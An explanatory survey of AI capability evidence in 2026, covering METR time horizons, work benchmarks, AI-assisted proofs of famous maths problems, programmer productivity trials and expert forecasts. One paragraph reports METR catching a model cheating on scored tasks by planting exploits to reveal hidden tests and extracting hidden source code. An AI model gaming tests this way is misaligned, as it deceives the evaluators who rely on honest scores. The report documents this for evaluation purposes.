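| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours but an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be 73 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

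Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. METR's first estimates for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether such gaps arise because an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. If so, its success rate would fall exponentially as tasks get longer, much as in LeCun's argument about compounding errors. The 80% horizon would then be about 32% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The measured figure is shorter, so a constant failure rate cannot be the whole explanation.

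Differences between tasks of the same length probably explain much of the rest. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. If some short tasks are hard for a model and some long ones are easy, its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it reaches 80% only on much shorter tasks.

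### From 50 minutes to a working week

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

Models improved partly because they recovered better from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that in 12 of GPT-4's 31, the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1 did this in only 2 of 32, though it abandoned the task too early in 16.

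METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of the results, plus a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
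| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks, so the exact figures depend heavily on which tasks are in the set.

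The doubling time for horizons depends on the starting date. In METR's January 2026 analysis, it was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196 days, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days.

By May 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models could finish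 was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. But the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, so "a week" is a rough figure.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

The older set had the same weakness to a lesser degree. METR had timed people on only five of the set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of all 228 tasks had no valid human time and relied on an expert's estimate.

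*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises METR's wide confidence intervals. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly better. A commenter replies that designing long tasks and timing people on them is slow, and that even the incomplete set of tasks had taken several researcher-years.

The overlap is also less of a problem than it looks. If METR chose unusually easy tasks, its estimates would be too high for all models, but the comparison between models would change much less. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any single horizon.

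*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports the trend. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Individual horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's average human times also leave out people who failed. Accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder than they appeared from the successful people's times. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

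Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's scale are equally hard. They fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons passed through the range of two to 30 minutes between 2023 and early 2025, so the growth in those years may exaggerate how much the models improved. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

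### Software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's graph often suggest AI could soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that conclusion because most of its tasks are about software, and few jobs consist of well-specified tasks that a program can score.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is METR's best reply to the criticism, but it is limited because even the messier tasks had automatic scores, which much real work lacks.

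The people METR timed were also new to each task. In a small experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to repair METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, not what the maintainers' times would. If this holds more widely, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours might take an insider half an hour to an hour and a half. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

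METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, but with less reliable data. Horizons were growing exponentially there too, though their lengths differed widely. METR expects the same model's horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model with a horizon of a week in programming might have a horizon of minutes in another job.

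Models can also cheat on automatically scored tests. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Human reviewers check the runs that METR's software flags, but the model's time horizon still depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

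### Horizons on companies' own work

In November 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of the difference. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon on internal work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate the horizons METR's method would have given for the same models. These were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

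These multiples are rough because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons instead of measuring them. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a fifth of employees' requests were impossible, even a perfect model could not exceed an 80% success rate on tasks of any length. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of several objections.

Even if the true gap is several times smaller, it is a strong reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of ordinary work a model can do. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This slower growth is a bigger problem than the gap's size for forecasts that extend the trend, because a widening gap between tests and real work would delay later predictions more and more, rather than by a fixed time.

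### Freelance projects and professional tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, tests whether AI can complete whole projects that somebody paid for. It uses 240 projects collected from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each came with the client's instructions, any necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, comparing it with the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

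Half of the projects had taken the freelancers more than 11.5 hours, but length alone does not explain such a low score. If a model with GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes saw its odds of success halve with each doubling of length, as in the example above, it would complete about 24% of software tasks lasting 11.5 hours. The kind of work must also have mattered. Checking an animation or a building design requires good vision, which was a weakness of the models at the time. The 2.5% result is more than a year old and covers none of the models released in 2026.

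OpenAI published a far more favourable result in the same month. Its GDPval test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compared each model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and rated the leading model's work at least as good in just under half of the comparisons. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) concluded in *GDPval* that the best models were approaching the quality of industry experts.

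Both tests compare AI with paid professionals, so the difference comes mostly from the kind of work they include. A typical GDPval task asks for one document, presentation or spreadsheet, with instructions that explain what it should contain. An RLI project may require several files that fit together, often including drawings, video or three-dimensional models. For example, an AI system might do well on a GDPval-style task, such as writing a report on a planned house from an architect's notes, but fail at an RLI-style project, such as producing consistent floor plans and a realistic picture of the same house.

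Neither score estimates the share of jobs AI could take over. GDPval leaves out much of the work around a task, such as finding out what the client needs. The RLI includes more of the finished product but covers only work sold as freelance projects. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more reasoning, more background information and better supporting software, so a company's results could differ from the published ones.

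### Using a computer

According to Epoch AI, models in the original OSWorld test do simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet as a different file type. In August 2026 the best system completed 90.2% of the tasks, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are much longer than those in the original OSWorld, and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 in the original test. Each task has an average of about 27 scoring checkpoints. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, full completion counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed.

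The choice between full-completion and partial scores makes a large difference. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 fully completes 44.3% of the tasks but has a partial score of 77.7%, so it earned an average of about 60% of the credit on the tasks it did not finish. Partly finished work is sometimes useful, but an expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong bank account still has to be sent back. According to Atlas Cloud, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September. That would be far above Claude Opus 5's result if it is a full-completion score, but slightly below it if it is a partial score.

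The models tested when OSWorld 2.0 came out could generally operate the programs. *OSWorld2.0* attributes their failures to losing track of conditions, missing information that arrived during the task, guessing instead of asking the user, and not checking the result. The models struggled most when they had to recover information not visible on the screen. A person booking a business trip might face all of these problems if the budget changed by email after they had started searching for flights.

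In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes the model as better than its predecessors at filling in routine gaps and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. But the company reported a score of only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office automation. In autumn 2026, simple computer tasks were close to solved, but longer office work was still unreliable.

### Controlling a robot

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

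Such a score depends on how much of the movement the model has to control. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained to move the robot. The controller handles part of the task for the model, as the harness did in the game tests. Anthropic concluded that leading models could not control humanoid robots without such a controller.

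### Who sets the goal and checks the result

In most of these tests, a person had already decided what to do and how to recognise success. Even in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where players had to work out the goal, the designers had set one. Much professional work also involves deciding which problem is worth solving, and results on that kind of work are weaker.

METR included some of this work in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, then had its own researchers judge whether they would use them. None of the designs was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas all models had been clearly below it a year earlier. But METR has too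 few tasks of this kind to reliably estimate the rate of improvement.

Agents had similar trouble when they ran whole research projects. R&D World describes an experiment in which agents worked for six days with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject".

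The newest models still fall short on long, independent work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

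Training probably explains much of this difference. Developers can train models with reinforcement learning on millions of programming problems because software can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. Automatic checks also help agents catch mistakes as they work, whereas an agent that chose a bad hypothesis may not discover the mistake for days.

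A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can work independently once someone has defined the task and provided a way to check the result. It is much weaker evidence that the model could choose the task, notice when the instructions no longer make sense, or judge whether the finished work is good.

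## Results outside tests in mathematics and everyday work

Long, independent work is unusually easy to define and check in mathematics, because open problems have exact statements and software can verify a proof line by line. In autumn 2026, AI systems helped settle several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Experiments on ordinary programming have found much smaller effects, and the first found that AI slowed people down. A single proof shows that AI can help solve a long-standing problem, but not how often it will. A randomised trial measures the average effect on particular people and tasks, and a survey records what people believe about their own work.

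### Infinite speeds in the equations of fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, treating water or air as continuous rather than as separate molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex. The vortex becomes narrower and longer, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. No real fluid can do this, so the proof reveals a limit of the equations as a description of real fluids.

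About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. They ran on an unreleased model, could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and sent each other 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

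OpenAI's staff made several important decisions. After hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, they set agents to work on all the open ones. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also added easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They later used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on.

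The agents could also build on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had worked out how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that the larger motions in such a flow amplify tiny ripples, which take over just in time to amplify even smaller ones. By 2023 the pair had used this method on the Euler equations, but only with a force too irregular for the prize problem. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story.

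Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been pursuing the same approach with language models for about a year. They announced a solution to the Euler problem with a smooth force 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from the pair's unpublished work, some of which they had done with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

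### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregularly prime numbers can be spread. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a simple version. If every whole number x above 1 had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, we would expect about 78,627 primes below one million. There are actually 78,498, which is 129 fewer. The hypothesis is that, as the range grows, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 here. It was originally stated as a claim that all the important zeros of a function called the zeta function lie on one line.

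In August 2026, a staff member at Anthropic asked Claude to try to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reports that it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, drawing on decades of research by mathematicians. Aaronson notes that by October, AI had also proved that no nontrivial zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, improving on the previous limit of 1/2.

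On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof, developed with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. Claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, but volunteers confirmed this one within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

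- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- The code proves that exact statement and not an easier one. Two independent programs compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several proof checkers in different programming languages accepted it, so a bug in one of them could not explain the result.

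*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two very different ideas that both appeared in a simplified version of the problem, then found a realistic setting with the same structure. From there, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

One of Claude's suggestions concerned multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root, as (x − 1)² has the root 1 twice. The mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used multiplicity to prove a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, so Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, or 1,000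 if X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

Alpöge's published timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov's method. Claude failed in August and succeeded in November, but the two attempts don't show how much difference Alpöge made, since the model may also have improved in between.

Some reports exaggerated the length of the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but later called this a joke and gave the real length as 60,000. Within a week, Luke Sernau and collaborators had reduced the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026).

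### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe turns on its stand, every point moves except those on the axis. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation, because the rotation never takes a point out of it. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. Bounded linear operators are operations that keep straight lines straight and never stretch anything by more than a fixed factor. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles, and may have infinitely many dimensions. The subspace must be larger than a single point and smaller than the whole space, and it must include its own boundary.

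*Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* (Brownlowe, 2023) describes a 13-page paper that claimed to solve a problem mathematicians had worked on for more than half a century. In December 2026, Anthropic published a different paper, signed by Claude, that resolves the problem in the negative by constructing a bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace.

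An internal Claude model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the Lean proof separately and ran it through three proof checkers. It also confirmed that the formal statement covers Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for some Banach spaces, a broader family in which angles need not be defined, but these did not answer the question for Hilbert spaces.

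### Are the proofs original?

These results refute the crudest form of the claim that language models only repeat patterns from their training data. A model that can only repeat or lightly edit old proofs could not have solved these problems, because nobody had a valid proof to copy. The results fit much better with the more careful claim that models recombine techniques that people invented.

In the Navier–Stokes proofs, for example, the agents could draw on a strategy by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had already identified the remaining step. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that a fluid can reach infinite speeds with no outside force. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof follows a path experts expected, building an approximate solution numerically and then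 proving that an exact one exists nearby.

Gary Marcus applies the criticism to the Riemann proof too. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that Claude could not have found it without an exceptional mathematician guiding the work. Marcus also knew of no new technique or concept in the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This also suggests recombination on a very large scale.

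The chain of theta lifts is the best evidence on the other side. By Alpöge's account, Claude proposed a way around the main obstacle as well as carrying out a plan. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so the account is not independent, but Alpöge is the only person who saw the whole process. Torres reports that two number theorists who had no part in the proof, Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano, were already discussing what its new ideas could lead to. Aaronson makes the same point ironically in a title that refers to "stochastic parrots", a 2021 term for language models that supposedly combine words without understanding them.

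Recombination is a weak reason to deny that a proof is original, because human mathematicians also build on existing methods. Tao points out that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers resemble an older technique called convex integration, and nobody values their work less because of the resemblance. A more informative test would be whether other mathematicians use ideas from the AI proofs elsewhere. They have to understand the proofs first, which Aaronson expects to take years for the Riemann hypothesis. Tao ranked three AI-assisted proofs released on 20 November by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last.

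Torres describes a study in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who studies the written proof, however readable it is, is not studying the argument that Lean verified.

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could harm the field. Engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work, so a solution would change little for them. Mathematicians valued the problem mainly because working on it could produce new methods. If a machine supplies an answer that nobody can learn from, the field loses a good problem and gains little.

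### How often AI succeeds

Famous successes don't show how many attempts failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, acknowledges that earlier successes could have come on problems that happened to be easy for machines. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but one success, even on a problem chosen in advance, isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

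In an earlier project, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems and did report its failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it covered so many areas at once. These results date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 would succeed.

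The amount of human guidance also varies widely. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. Those results are evidence against the idea that AI always needs an expert to guide it, although none was as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

A reliable check makes a large number of attempts worthwhile. Suppose 10,000 independent attempts at a proof each have a one in 1,000 chance of being right. About ten will succeed, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. A proof checker can pick out the correct proofs, which people would otherwise have to find among about 9,990 failures, many of them convincing. OpenAI's agents shared ideas instead of working independently, but they benefited from checking in the same way.

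Marcus argues that success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people or more wrote over several years. Biology and business have nothing comparable. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return.

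A physics paper from the same month proposes a quantum theory of gravity that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who also works at OpenAI, developed using GPT-6 Astra. The 83-page paper remains unverified and contested, according to VentureBeat. Software could check the paper's algebra, but not whether gravity behaves as the theory describes.

Even in mathematics, a person must judge whether a formal statement captures the original question. Anthropic's November proof about VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, came with a warning that only AI readers had made this judgment. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had settled the wording of the formal statement before the proof existed.

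Yudkowsky draws a more worrying conclusion from the same facts. If the methods work for anything with a definite test, they should also work for improving AI, since developers can measure whether a new model performs better. Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that testability matters but disagree about how much important work has a good test. For example, software can check the arithmetic in a tax return, but deciding whether a trip was really for business takes judgement.

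### Experiments with experienced programmers

In programming, tests can show that a change works, but the people who maintain the software must decide whether the code is clear and fits the rest of the project. METR ran a randomised trial of this kind of work between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) contrasts these real tasks with the artificial ones in earlier studies, which had broadly found that AI made programmers faster.

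The developers listed tasks they planned to do and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. If they had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mainly on easy tasks, which would have made it look more helpful than it was. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) recalls in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers nevertheless believed AI had made them faster.

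METR (2025) worried that people would take this result to mean AI was not useful in general. Its own tests showed that models of the time could complete some tasks that took people one to two hours. The developers' familiarity with their projects may explain part of the difference between the two results. People who maintain a piece of software work on it much faster than newcomers, as METR's contractors showed, so they may have less time to save.

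METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR (2026) considers the data very weak evidence for the size of any speedup, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI.

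One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose this developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way. All ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of almost half. If the developer leaves the large task out of the trial, the other nine take 18 hours with or without AI, and the trial shows no benefit.

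METR therefore thinks that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. But some of the problems could have biased the estimates in either direction. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others wrote better or worse code depending on whether they could use AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from holding back tasks, but would make recruitment even harder. The trial also tested tools from late 2025, so it cannot show how much the models of late 2026 help.

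### Time saved and new bottlenecks

Data from companies suggest that some of the time saved in writing code is offset by extra work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. These data cover far more people than METR's trials, but nobody assigned the tools at random, so other changes at the companies may have contributed to the results.

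Developers may not notice this extra work. According to *Vibe Coding*, most respondents to a 2025 survey by DORA, a software development research programme, felt that AI had boosted their work. But in Faros AI's records, the time spent reviewing the same developers' code was rising steeply.

Both findings can be true, because one person may save time writing code while a colleague spends longer reviewing it. But feeling faster is weak evidence that AI saved time, since the developers in METR's first trial mistakenly believed it had made them faster.

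### AI's share of work inside the laboratories

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. Early that year, one tool, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of the code changes on the public platform GitHub, according to METR. The laboratories' staff know the tools well and can use models before anyone else, so their experience may show what other workplaces will see later, or it may be an exception.

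The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up a laboratory's progress. In an internal study at Anthropic, engineers estimated that AI had made them much more productive, and the number of code changes per engineer per day rose. *Vibe Coding* objects that the number of changes measures the volume of output, not productivity. An engineer who completes twice as many changes may have done twice as much useful work, divided the same work into smaller pieces, or left colleagues with more to check. If testing a new idea requires a month-long training run, writing the code in an hour instead of a day hardly shortens the wait for the result.

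## Expert surveys and forecasts

AI experts in surveys have expected AGI much later than some well-known individual forecasters do. In spring 2026 the median expert on one large panel expected AGI around 2050, if it came this century. In November the *AI 2027* scenario team thought AI would probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027. These forecasts are about different events, and in one survey two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates about 70 years apart.

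### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers responded, 15% of those contacted.

Some survey respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group forecast "full automation of labour", the point when machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not whether employers would use it. The survey team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

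The two dates are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so a machine that did every task better than people should also be able to do the job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap but suggested possible causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations, unlike the one about tasks, was asked after people had considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and this may have changed their expectations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found a similar gap in a 2016 survey, which put full automation 122 years away.

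The format of the question also mattered. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for machine intelligence to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half estimated its chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers gave both equal weight.

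The survey is now mainly a record of how opinion changed after ChatGPT appeared. The predicted date for machine intelligence moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but was 13 years earlier, at 2047, in the next survey.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, and 475 people responded. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and about a fifth were students. Of those who answered the question about AGI, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

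The question behind this result did not ask when AGI would arrive, although the result is often quoted as evidence that AGI is far away. Someone who expected a new kind of memory to bring AGI in 2028 could have given the same answer as someone who expected it to take a century. What counts as a current approach is also unclear. Reasoning models were only months old at the time, and people could disagree about whether the agents of late 2026 are scaled-up versions of them or something new.

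Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% probably describes only part of the sample. Almost 62% of those who answered on reasoning believed that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, which gives an idea of what many thought was missing.

### The LEAP panel of 2026

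The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey held between 20 April and 11 May.

Its definition of AGI requires a commercial AI system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system that met these criteria for accountants, lawyers and programmers but not for film editors would not qualify.

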